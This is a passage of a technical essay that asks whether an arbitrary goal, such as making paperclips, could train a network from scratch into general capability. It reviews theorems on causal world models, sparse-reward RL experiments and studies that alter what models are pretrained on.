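An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers this situation, in which one goal is fixed and the environment varies. The paper gives the example of a doctor who judges how much danger patients are in. The doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't practise on the new ward first. To make good decisions after every change of this kind, the doctor must know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

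In the formal version, a change might set a variable to a chosen value, shift it by a fixed amount, or apply one of several such operations at random. The agent knows which change has occurred. If it makes the best decision after every possible change, its decisions reveal the causal relations among all the variables that influence its objective, together with their probabilities. As with the lever, the proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The result has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how widely results vary but not their average, and so never changes the best decision.

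This is the best support for the argument from sub-goals. A paperclip maker that could cope with any change in the world would have to understand everything that affects paperclip production, which might include steel prices, power cuts and wars. It could use the same causal model to pursue any other objective that depends on those variables. But it could remain ignorant of anything that didn't affect paperclips. How much an agent must understand to pursue a single goal therefore depends on how much of the world affects that goal and on how many changes the agent must handle.

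The theorem sets a very high standard on the second point, because it covers changes to every variable in the environment. Its proof also applies only to decisions that don't affect the circumstances that determine their value, such as a forecast of rain. But a paperclip maker changes its surroundings with almost everything it does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do have such effects.

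Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to work out from experience which environment they are in. They prove that such an agent's memory must distinguish two environments if they require different actions in the same state. The proof doesn't require it to distinguish environments that call for the same action. Suppose two factories contain completely different machines, but in both the right response to a red light is to pull the left-hand lever. An agent that only has to respond to the light can treat the factories as identical. To recover how each factory works, Yamin and colleagues have to add goals that test the agent's predictions and assume that its memory holds enough information to evaluate them. Nayebi makes the same point more generally, that such theorems can't show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

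All of these theorems assume a competent agent and derive what it must contain, so they don't show that training would produce one. Richens and Everitt suggest that the usefulness of causal models could explain how narrow training objectives lead to general competence, but they warn that an incentive to learn such a model doesn't make a simple reward signal sufficient. The training data may lack the necessary information. For example, records of which patients had which symptoms and diseases don't generally determine which causes which.

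The argument from sub-goals may make the arbitrary-objective claim more plausible. If making paperclips reliably in a changing world requires a model of much of the economy, a blank network would have to learn all of it from the paperclip count alone. Contrastive RL can also learn from the states an agent reaches along the way, so it might avoid this problem even with a single goal, but none of the theorems shows whether it would.

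## Experiments with learning from sparse rewards

For more than a decade, researchers have tried to train agents from random weights on rewards that the agents almost never receive. Agents that relied on the reward alone usually learned nothing. The successes are more informative about the arbitrary-objective claim, because in each case the researchers had to add something the reward did not provide.

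### Why the gradient vanishes

Most RL on language models uses policy gradients. A policy is a network that gives a probability to each action it could take next. Each batch of attempts changes the weights in this direction:

average over attempts of (reward × direction that makes the attempt more likely)

An attempt that earns 0 adds nothing to the average. If every attempt earns 0, the weights don't change, even if one attempt failed only at the last step. Scoring failures as −1 doesn't help. The method then lowers the probability of each failed attempt, but the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to one, so the updates cancel out on average.

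A task might require 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time and a reward only for getting all 20 right. A random policy would succeed about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, its first reward would take about 35 years. With the same task and reward, a pretrained policy that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time would succeed in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its attempts, which would give it about a dozen successes to learn from in its first hundred attempts.

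The random policy would be hard to train even if we could calculate its gradient exactly, without waiting for a successful attempt, because the gradient is tiny. In a typical policy, the network gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the score of one correct option increases the expected reward at a rate equal to the chance of completing the whole task times the chance of getting that step wrong. This rate is about 0.012 for the pretrained policy and 18 billion times smaller for the random policy.

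*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a similar result for a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, where the gradient can shrink exponentially as the chain gets longer. The paper shows that a tiny gradient reliably indicates a near-optimal policy only if the policy already visits the states that a good policy would visit. Even a policy that has never left the first room of a game can have a tiny gradient. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) proves that the gradient of any policy that acts with some randomness goes to zero as rewards become rarer.

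Language models also learn little when rewards are rare. *ANCORA* (2026) considers a model that produces a valid answer once in 256 attempts and is trained by comparing attempts in groups of eight. About 97% of the groups contain no valid answer and contribute nothing to training. Even a successful attempt may not help much. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a small language model at the start of RL and finds that, on problems beyond a critical length, the gradient is exponentially small even when an attempt earns a reward. At that stage the model attends almost equally to every part of the problem, so the reward barely favours one way of reading it over another.

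Rewarding partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to learn a task. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions to maths problems and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first mistake. A reward for the final answer alone gives no credit for those steps. They also prove that, for an idealised problem with H steps and few correct paths, the number of attempts needed grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ/H when only the final answer is rewarded, but no faster than H when correct opening steps are rewarded too. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a 20-step problem would need about 52,000 attempts in the first case and 20 in the second.

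But someone has to be able to recognise a correct step. *ANCORA* reports that giving partial credit to well-formed but wrong answers made training worse.

### How much information a reward carries

Information theory gives another way to measure the problem. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

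−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

An attempt provides the most information, 1 bit, when the probability of success, p, is 0.5. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each attempt provides about 0.011 bits, since the learner could have guessed the result nearly every time. In the 20-step task, each attempt provides about 0.53 bits with the pretrained policy and about 0.00000000004 bits with the random policy.

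Suppose someone shows the random policy all 20 correct choices. Each choice is one of four equally likely options, so it provides 2 bits, and the whole demonstration provides 40 bits. The policy would need about a trillion attempts of its own to get as much information, on average, from the reward.

Dwarkesh Patel makes the same comparison for text in his essay *bits per sample*. The most a model can learn from the next token is its prediction loss on that token, in bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained model can learn about 17 bits from each token. If it had to guess the token and was told only whether the guess was right, it would learn about 0.0002 bits per guess. The two methods become comparable only once the model is often right. Patel argues that this happens late in training, because raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 should take about as much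 computation as raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

The gap is even larger for long tasks. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that text prediction provides up to 16 bits of information per token at the start of training and about 3 bits later. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail. For tasks that take a million tokens, Ord estimates that this provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as prediction does. He warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in text, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little use.

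Given these numbers, it is hard to see why RL on language models works at all. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge points out that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and that ten steps can be enough for a clear gain. He speculates that this is because the few bits in a reward are all about the task, while most of the bits in text prediction concern details that don't affect success. He also says that training a model to reproduce its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though it gives the model a correction at every token. If he is right, counting bits is a poor way to compare methods of training a model that is already competent.

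However, Millidge agrees with those who argue from bit counts that sparse rewards give an untrained network too little information. A pretrained model may need only a small, precise adjustment, which a few relevant bits can provide, but an untrained network has to learn perception, language and knowledge of the world from the same few bits. He thinks this also explains why larger networks helped so much with text prediction and so little with older kinds of RL, since a larger network doesn't learn any faster when the reward supplies so little information.

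A competent model can also turn one bit of reward into much more feedback. In Liu, Shi and colleagues' *SRPO* (2026), a language model reviews its finished attempt and writes short notes on what went wrong. With those notes in its context, the same model then grades every token of new attempts made without them. The amount of feedback grows with the length of the attempt, but the method depends on the model being able to diagnose its own mistakes, which an untrained network can't do.

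### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of sparse rewards is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, avoid a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. An agent pressing buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, the DeepMind system that learned dozens of other Atari games from the screen and the score, still had 0 points after 200 million frames.

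Researchers made progress on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by rewarding agents for exploring as well as for scoring. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), the agent earned a bonus for reaching situations it had rarely seen, and its average score rose to 3,439 within 100 million frames. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler way to measure novelty. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar screens, so its error can serve as the bonus. This was the first method to beat the average human player at the game without using demonstrations or the game's internal state.

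Even with a bonus, an agent can struggle to get back to a promising place. *Go-Explore* (2019) records the places the agent has reached, returns it to one of them and explores from there. It scored 43,763 on average, and 666,474 when the researchers gave it extra knowledge about the game. The comparison with earlier methods isn't entirely fair, because it was partly trained in a version of the game without randomness. In *First return, then explore* (2020), an improved version passed the human record of 1.2 million. The team first had to fix a bug that turned scores above a million into large negative rewards. Nobody had noticed the bug because no earlier method had come close to scoring that much.

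*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* avoids the search. Its agent starts near the end of a human player's recorded game, where a reward is only a few moves away, and the starting point moves back as the agent improves. In the 20-step task, an agent trained this way would first practise only the last choice, where a random guess is right one time in four. If it learned each choice before moving back to the previous one, it would need about four guesses per choice, or 80 in total, instead of a trillion attempts.

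In all of these experiments, the goal was still to score in Montezuma's Revenge, but the agent could learn something, or at least start from somewhere useful, before it was able to score. Each experiment produced an agent that could play the game, which is a long way from general capability.

Learning from scratch with sparse rewards remains an open problem. Cho and Tran make several copies of their agent and train them with bonuses that encourage them to spread out. When a copy finds the real reward, the method calculates how to change the original agent's weights so that a few rounds of exploration would lead there again. The method outperformed the alternatives they tested, but Cho and Tran note that more bonuses require more experience and that shorter exploration could fail in complex environments.

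### Learning from failures and demonstrations

Another approach is to treat a failed attempt as a success at something else. If a robot is supposed to push a block to the left but pushes it to the right, it can still learn how to push blocks to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the outcome as the goal. In one test, an agent had to flip a row of switches, one at a time, until they matched a target pattern, with no credit for a partial match. A standard learner could manage up to 13 switches. With hindsight, it could manage 50, which have about a quadrillion possible patterns.

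Hindsight relabeling helps only when failed attempts include behavior relevant to the task. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm the task of lifting a block to a point in the air. With hindsight alone, the robot never learned the task, because random movements almost never grasp a block and so there were no successful lifts to relabel. In the original hindsight experiments, the robot began half of its attempts already holding the block, and lifting it then became the easiest of the three tasks.

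Nair and colleagues instead recorded 100 human demonstrations in virtual reality and had the robot learn from both the demonstrations and the reward. When rewarded only for a complete stack of three blocks, the robot succeeded 99% of the time. Copying the demonstrations without RL succeeded 1% of the time, and hindsight without demonstrations 0%. The robot stacked four blocks 54% of the time, but it also needed to start some attempts partway through a demonstration. It stacked six blocks 32% of the time, but this required a reward for each block placed, and the figure comes from a single training run.

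Two of the results suggest that an agent needs more than a good start and frequent rewards. When the robot first copied the demonstrations and then switched to RL, it did no better than with copying alone. The part of the system that estimated the value of actions was still untrained, and its bad estimates destroyed the copied skill almost immediately. Rewarding the robot for each block also caused a problem when it wasn't trained to keep copying the demonstrations. A robot building a stack of four added one block and stopped, since trying to place another might knock down the tower and lose the reward it already had.

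OpenAI tested the value of pretraining on a larger scale in the video game Minecraft, where a player has to gather wood, make tools and mine better materials with them. In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) recorded the key presses and mouse movements of contractors over about 2,000 hours of play. They trained a network on these recordings to work out a player's actions from video. They used this network to label 70,000 hours of gameplay from the internet, then trained a second network on the labelled video to predict what a player would do next.

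RL then rewarded the pretrained agent for obtaining the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. Making one takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions, and the agent learned to do it in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to reliably collect wood, the first item on the list. Rewards for intermediate steps weren't enough without pretraining, because the agent rarely reached even the first step. Fine-tuning also worked much worse without a penalty for drifting from the pretrained agent's behaviour, which fits the earlier result in which RL destroyed the skill Nair's robot had copied.

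### Strong agents without human data

A system can learn from sparse rewards without pretraining on human behaviour. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, which started from random weights, knew only the rules of the game and received a reward only when a game ended. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

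AlphaZero receives its reward far more often than a learner in the 20-step task, though the two rewards look equally sparse. When two beginners play Go, one of them wins, however badly they play. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate. In games without draws, its chance of winning therefore stays near 50%, where each result provides the most information. AlphaZero also learns from every move. Before moving, it explores hundreds of possible continuations, which usually leads to a better choice than its first guess. Training then brings the first guess closer to the result of the search. This works because AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to simulate the consequences of a move exactly, which a paperclip maker could not do in the real world.

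The learning method was general, but each game required a new network trained from scratch. Ord points out that DeepMind's Go agent could beat any human at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. He adds that training DeepMind's Atari system on one game usually made it harder for the system to learn another.

DreamerV3 learns to predict environments whose rules it hasn't been given. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress what the agent sees, reconstruct it from the compressed version, and predict what will happen next and how much reward will follow. The agent practises on sequences the network generates. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, and DreamerV3 became the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data.

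One experiment compared two sources of DreamerV3's knowledge by separately blocking what the network learned from reconstructing its observations and what it learned from predicting rewards. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, which is the same task whether the agent is looking for diamonds or anything else. The agent still needed the reward to choose its actions, but it learned most of its useful representation of the world from reconstruction.

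DreamerV3's success in Minecraft is consistent with OpenAI's failure there when starting from random weights. DreamerV3 had simpler controls, and blocks broke faster, so random behaviour was more likely to produce a first piece of wood. It also earned rewards for 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. DreamerV3 used the same settings for every task but trained a new network for each one, so its success at 150 tasks isn't evidence that a single agent can have 150 skills.

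DeepMind came closer to a general agent by training a single network on a huge range of tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), its Open-Ended Learning Team built a simulated world called XLand, with changing landscapes, movable objects and other players. A program generated goals such as standing near a purple ball or keeping out of an opponent's sight. It also chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, so the agent kept earning rewards as it improved. After training on millions of tasks, the agents could play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that weren't included in their training. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team gave a similar agent a memory that lasted over several attempts. It could experiment with an unfamiliar task and improve within a few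 tries, about as fast as human players.

The XLand agents are the most general of the systems trained from scratch on rewards, but all their tasks took place in one kind of world. An agent that can find a hidden ball in XLand can't read a contract, because its training included nothing that would teach it to.

### A single hard goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) obtained complex behaviour with one goal, whereas XLand's developers needed millions. In three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block into a bin or insert a peg into a hole, and in the fourth, an agent had to find its way through a spiral maze. In each task, the agent received one example of the finished state, such as the lid on the box, and no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

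On each robot task, the researchers ran 600,000 attempts with random actions and saw no successes. Their agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. In the maze it took 11,724. Well before it first succeeded at the robot tasks, the agent had learned useful skills: moving the robot's hand, then pushing the object around, and then picking it up.

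The agent could learn from failures because the goal wasn't its only source of feedback. The method, contrastive RL, stores everything that happens during an attempt. It then takes one moment from the record, consisting of a situation and an action, and trains a network to pick out the state that really came later from a set of candidates. The other candidates come from different moments. The network gives each candidate a score, and the main part of the loss is

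−log(e^(score of the true future) / sum of e^(score) over all candidates)

If a question has 256 candidate answers, an untrained network has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the right one, so learning the answer provides up to 8 bits of information. Even an attempt that comes nowhere near the goal can supply a question like this at every step. As the network improves, its scores indicate which actions are likely to lead to which states, and the policy learns to choose actions that score highly for a given goal.

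The paper's title is only half right about what the agent needs. The agent always aims at the one hard goal during its attempts, but between attempts the policy trains on many different goals, using everything that happened along the way. The researchers call the method a multi-task algorithm, and the policy performed worse when they trained it only on the hard goal.

Other methods did much worse with the same single goal. A standard RL algorithm rarely reached it, even with hand-designed rewards that increased as the agent made progress. Those rewards were also frequent, so the frequency of feedback can't fully explain why the successful method worked. A method that proposed its own intermediate goals succeeded only in the maze. The network's structure also mattered. In the successful version, one part of the network represents the current situation and action, another represents a possible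 future, and the score measures how well they match. When the researchers replaced this with a single network that took in everything at once, the agent stopped exploring effectively.

The single hard goal also worked better than a set of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. The agent became more resistant to disturbances, such as someone moving the object by up to five centimetres, perhaps because it had seen more situations during training. Agents from separate training runs learned different ways to get the block into the bin. One pushed the block against a wall and flicked it in, while another picked it up and dropped it in gently. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach had expected the method to fail and say they can't clearly explain why it explores so well.

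They also gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze. It seemed to head towards the goal and then got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving a blank network a hopelessly remote objective. The agent learned to do more than move at random, but its goal kept it in one part of a small maze.

Later work supports Millidge's explanation of why larger networks helped so little in older RL. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) trained agents from scratch with a contrastive objective, which gives larger networks something to learn from every moment of experience. Its networks had up to 1,024 layers, while researchers had usually used between two and five. Depth improved performance by a factor of between 2 and 50, depending on the task, and some behaviours appeared only in the deeper networks.

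### Pointless goals and rich signals

In these experiments, the content of the goal mattered much less than the density and variety of the learning signal. Density largely determined whether an agent learned at all, and agents trained on more varied signals could do more kinds of things. Each AlphaZero network had a very dense signal about a single board game and became superhuman at that game. The most adaptable agents trained on rewards alone came from millions of goals like standing near a purple ball, which is no more worthwhile than making a paperclip. An untrained network would learn nothing from the goal of curing cancer if its only reward came with the cure.

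The content of a goal still matters indirectly, because it affects where an agent goes and how soon it can earn a reward. An agent with the goal of making money would go to markets and offices, while one with the goal of counting sand could stay on a beach. If both learn by predicting whatever they encounter, the first should learn more.

This evidence supports the arbitrary-objective claim for a network that learns only from a rare and distant reward, but the claim is much weaker for an agent that also learns to predict its surroundings. A developer who wanted to train an agent to make paperclips from the start could give it a world model or a contrastive objective, and it might learn a great deal before it made its first paperclip. Most of that knowledge would come from prediction, so the developer would in effect be pretraining the agent on its own experience. Nobody has yet shown that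 this can produce general capability from scratch, and an agent that started in an empty warehouse would have far less to predict than a language model has in its training text.

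## Experiments that change what a model is pretrained on

An agent that learns by predicting its surroundings can learn only what those surroundings contain. Researchers have tested how much this matters by altering one part of pretraining at a time. Some replaced the correct answers with random ones, and others replaced the text with meaningless patterns, changed the loss, or removed a subject from the data. Most of these experiments give the network feedback on every example, so they test whether an arbitrary objective can teach anything when feedback is plentiful.

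### Random labels on real photographs

An image network usually learns from photographs with labels such as "frog" or "truck". In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) assigned the labels at random, so one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. Predicting these labels is an objective at least as arbitrary as counting paperclips. The labels contain no information about the pictures, so the network can lower its loss only by memorising which picture has which label.

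In their main example, Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 randomly labelled images and then on 25,000 different ones. With suitable settings, it learned the second set faster than a network that started from random weights, even when the second set had real labels. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which changes how quickly a network learns afterwards and could have explained the benefit. But the benefit remained when they scaled the weights back to their original overall size.

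It came from the images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so small patches vary a lot in some ways, such as a gradual change from light to dark, and very little in others, such as a fine checkerboard. The directions of variation, ranked from the greatest to the least, are the data's principal components. After training on random labels, the weights in the network's first layer vary along the same directions. In symbols, if v is a principal component of the data, then

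Σₓ v = σ² v and Σ_w v = τ² v

where Σₓ and Σ_w are the covariance matrices of the data and the weights, and σ² and τ² are how much each varies along v. The paper proves this for idealised data with a bell-shaped distribution, using an argument from symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights favour any direction, so any direction that the trained weights favour on average must come from the data. Measurements on real photographs showed nearly the same alignment.

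To check whether this alignment caused the faster learning, the researchers drew new random weights with the same covariance as the trained ones. In a simple network, this recovered almost the whole gain. They then calculated starting weights for three layers from the images alone. After 100 steps of training on real labels, the network with these weights classified 40% of new images correctly, compared with 31% for one with an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps the gap had narrowed to 56% against 53%. Most of what the network had learned from random labels could therefore be obtained from the images alone.

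Pretraining on random labels can also slow later learning. The last layers of the network specialise in memorising the random labels, and in some settings many of their units began to output zero as soon as the new task started. A unit in this state passes back no gradient, so it may never recover, and the network has less capacity for the new task. This damage can hide the benefit in the early layers. Wider networks have more units to spare and were less affected. Even in the setting where random labels sped up learning, the network's final accuracy on real labels was lower than that of a network trained on real labels from the start.

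*How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022) includes a similar comparison for text. Small classifiers predicted a linguistic property of a sentence from each layer of several models. On one test, the best layer of a model trained on random targets scored 86.1, and the best layer of a model trained to fill in missing words scored 85.9. A high score doesn't mean that the model could write a sentence, because the input sentence already contains the property and the network may simply pass it along.

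### Text replaced by cellular automata

The opposite experiment keeps next-token prediction but replaces the text with something meaningless. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected that text is good training material more because of its structure than its meaning. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, they used data from cellular automata instead. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes step by step, with each cell's next colour depending on its own colour and those of its neighbours. Their grids were 12 by 12 with ten colours, and a tiny neural network with random weights determined how the cells changed.

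The researchers cut each grid into blocks of four cells and trained a language model to predict the next block, treating each block as a token. Each cell had ten possible values, so there were 10,000 possible tokens. Every sequence followed a new rule, so memorising old rules didn't help. The model had to work out the current rule from the earlier grids in the sequence and apply it to the next one. Predicting text sometimes requires the same skill, for example when a document introduces its own notation on the first page.

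The models, which had between 400 million and 3 billion weights, were trained first on 164 million tokens of automata and then on ordinary pretraining data (web text, mathematics or code). Their final perplexity was up to about 6% lower than that of models not trained on automata, and they reached the same perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. For the best 400-million-weight model, the paper reports a gain of 8.6%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a 6% lower perplexity means a loss about 0.06 lower.

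Test results also improved, mostly by small amounts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The gain on a programming test was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain was larger on BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, where the share solved within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

The automata were a better first stage than extra text, even when the text had ten times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts on text spends its early training on shallow patterns, such as which words often occur together, and that the automata offer no such shortcuts. Training on the automata may also have taught the models to search the context for earlier occurrences of the current token. After this stage, they had 22 times as many components that do this as untrained models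 did.

After the automata, every model went through ordinary training on text, code or mathematics, so none of them learned language from automata. The largest run used 98 billion tokens of text, more than 99.8% of its total. Before the GSM8K test, the model also trained on mathematical text and on the benchmark's own practice problems. The experiment shows that meaningless data can give a model a head start, but it doesn't test whether such data could replace text. The researchers' long-term plan is to pretrain entirely on synthetic data, but even then the model would learn what words mean from a smaller body of selected text afterwards.

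### Brackets, sorting and copying

Even simpler data can help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained their models on the output of short algorithms that sort lists, remove duplicates or produce correctly nested brackets. In one test, a small model saw 30 pairs of symbols, followed by the first symbol of one of those pairs, and had to supply the second. Accuracy was about 10% without this first stage and 98% after training on brackets, probably because closing a bracket correctly also requires looking back for its partner.

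The effect carried over to real text. Training first on 2.1 million procedural tokens let a model reach its usual loss on web text with 55% of the usual data, so each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of text. The model needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for mathematics, though the saving in mathematics took about five times as many procedural tokens. Using more than a small number of procedural tokens didn't always help. In one programming test, a model with 124 million weights solved some problems after the procedural stage, while an otherwise identical model solved none in up to 80 attempts at each.

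Two checks indicate that the order of the symbols mattered. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled each procedural sequence, keeping the same symbols but destroying the pattern, the benefit on the small tests disappeared. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, accuracy fell sharply. However, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), found that sorting and language prediction kept part of their gains after the weights were shuffled. In those cases, some of the improvement may come from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement.

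In the earlier paper, specialisation also hid a benefit, as it did with random labels. A model that had learned to copy sequences scored 18.8% on the lookup test when it kept all its trained weights. It scored 99.0% when it kept only the attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, and the rest started afresh. Testing only the complete model would have suggested that copying teaches almost nothing useful for lookup.

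Results differ on which layers account for the gain. Lee and colleagues found that most of it came from the attention layers, and that keeping the other layers made learning from web text worse. Jiang and colleagues found that for natural language, those other layers helped more than attention did. The two groups generated their data with different algorithms, and Shinnick and colleagues had already found that different algorithms improve different skills. For instance, training on brackets helped with lookup, and training on a simple automaton helped with addition when the digits came in reverse order. It therefore seems unlikely that any one kind of meaningless data teaches a general ability to reason.

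### How complicated the data should be

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) varied the complexity of the data while keeping the network and the loss the same. The data came from the simplest automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns an outcome to each of the eight possible colourings of three cells, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. Some rules soon turn the whole row one colour. Others make it repeat, look chaotic, or form intricate patterns that move and collide.

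The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on each rule they selected. They then froze each copy and trained only new input and output layers for puzzles about shapes on a grid and for predicting moves in chess games between strong players. Models trained on uniform or repeating rules took longer on average to master the puzzles. Models trained on intricate patterns, which were hard but possible to predict, did best at chess, while some trained on chaotic rules did poorly at both chess and the harder puzzles.

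Models trained on complicated rules also attended more to earlier rows, although the current row is enough to determine the next one. Their solution was apparently less direct than applying the eight-entry rule, and Zhang and colleagues think that learning to use earlier rows helped the models with the later tasks.

The rules that produce dull patterns are the most relevant to the paperclip example. A network trained to predict a row that always stays white gets feedback at every step, but has almost nothing to learn from it. The same is true of a paperclip counter that reads zero for years. Training a network to predict the counter, instead of rewarding it for raising the count, would solve the problem of rare feedback, but the network would just learn to predict zero.

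Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. Their results give this limited support. Nearly all the models eventually mastered the puzzles, so complexity mainly affected how quickly they learned, and the models learned chess moves from human games. The best level of complexity may also depend on the later task. Lee and colleagues found that training on fairly simple automata helped most with code, while more complicated ones helped most with web text. This roughly matched how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the code and the text.

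### Hidden words instead of next words

The experiments with automata changed the data but not the loss. To see what the loss contributes, researchers can train models on the same text with different losses. The main alternative to next-token prediction is masked prediction, which hides some of the words and trains the network to restore them. In "she poured the ___ over her cereal", the network can use the words on both sides of the blank.

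Next-token prediction and masked language modeling have closely related losses. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-token prediction as the special case of masked language modeling in which everything to the right is hidden. In the simplified setting of *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026), the two losses differ only in the context available for each prediction.

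In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) compared masked prediction with next-token prediction. They trained 38 models with between 210 million and 1 billion weights on the same English text in the same order, then trained each one further on a range of tasks. Masked prediction usually gave better results at classifying sentences and at finding the answer to a question in a passage. Next-token prediction did as well or better at labelling individual words, for example as the names of people or places.

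Next-token prediction also led early in training, for about the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps on classification and question answering. This may be because it is trained to predict every token, while the masked models in this comparison predicted only the 40% that were hidden. With the total amount of training fixed, spending the first quarter on next-token prediction and the rest on masked prediction reliably beat masked prediction alone.

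The tests favoured masked prediction because, during the final training on each task, every model could read the text in both directions, which the next-token models had not been trained to do before. None of the tasks involved writing at length, where next-token prediction has the obvious advantage. Much of the difference may therefore reflect how closely each loss resembled the test. Both losses produced useful models from the same text, and the choice between them mattered far less than replacing the text with a row of white cells would.

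### Rewards computed from text

A larger change is to bring reward into pretraining. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats each next token as a choice and shows that the ordinary prediction loss already contains an implicit reward for choosing correctly. It then adjusts that reward to change how the model spreads its probability over the alternatives.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and it earns a reward if the prediction is right. *RLP* (2025) uses a finer measure, which credits a short written thought according to how much it helps:

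reward = log(probability of the true next token with the thought) − log(probability without it)

If a thought raises the probability of the true token from 10% to 20%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The model can get a reward like this at every position in ordinary text, so the feedback is much more frequent and finer-grained than a single pass or fail at the end of a long task.

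These methods are a kind of RL, but everything they reward comes from the text, so switching from a prediction loss to a reward need not reduce what a model can learn. They would be a poor way to train a network from scratch, however, because a network with random weights would write gibberish for its thoughts, which would rarely help it predict the next word.

### The case for starting with reward

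*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that predicting text teaches models shortcuts that later RL can't fully undo. Text often records conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A model that reads "6 × 3 = 18" can memorise the answer, whereas "6 × 3 = 6 + 6 + 6 = 18" shows it a method. The paper proposes the more radical change of using reward from the beginning, so that models discover such methods themselves. It cites as precedent AlphaZero, which surpassed an earlier Go program that had first copied human games.

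Han and colleagues argue that current training falls short, and as evidence they asked six models to write very simple programs in two deliberately strange programming languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Befunge programs run along paths on a two-dimensional grid. The prompt explained the rules and gave examples. The tasks, which included printing a two-letter word and sorting five items, are easy in ordinary languages, but average accuracy was about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge.

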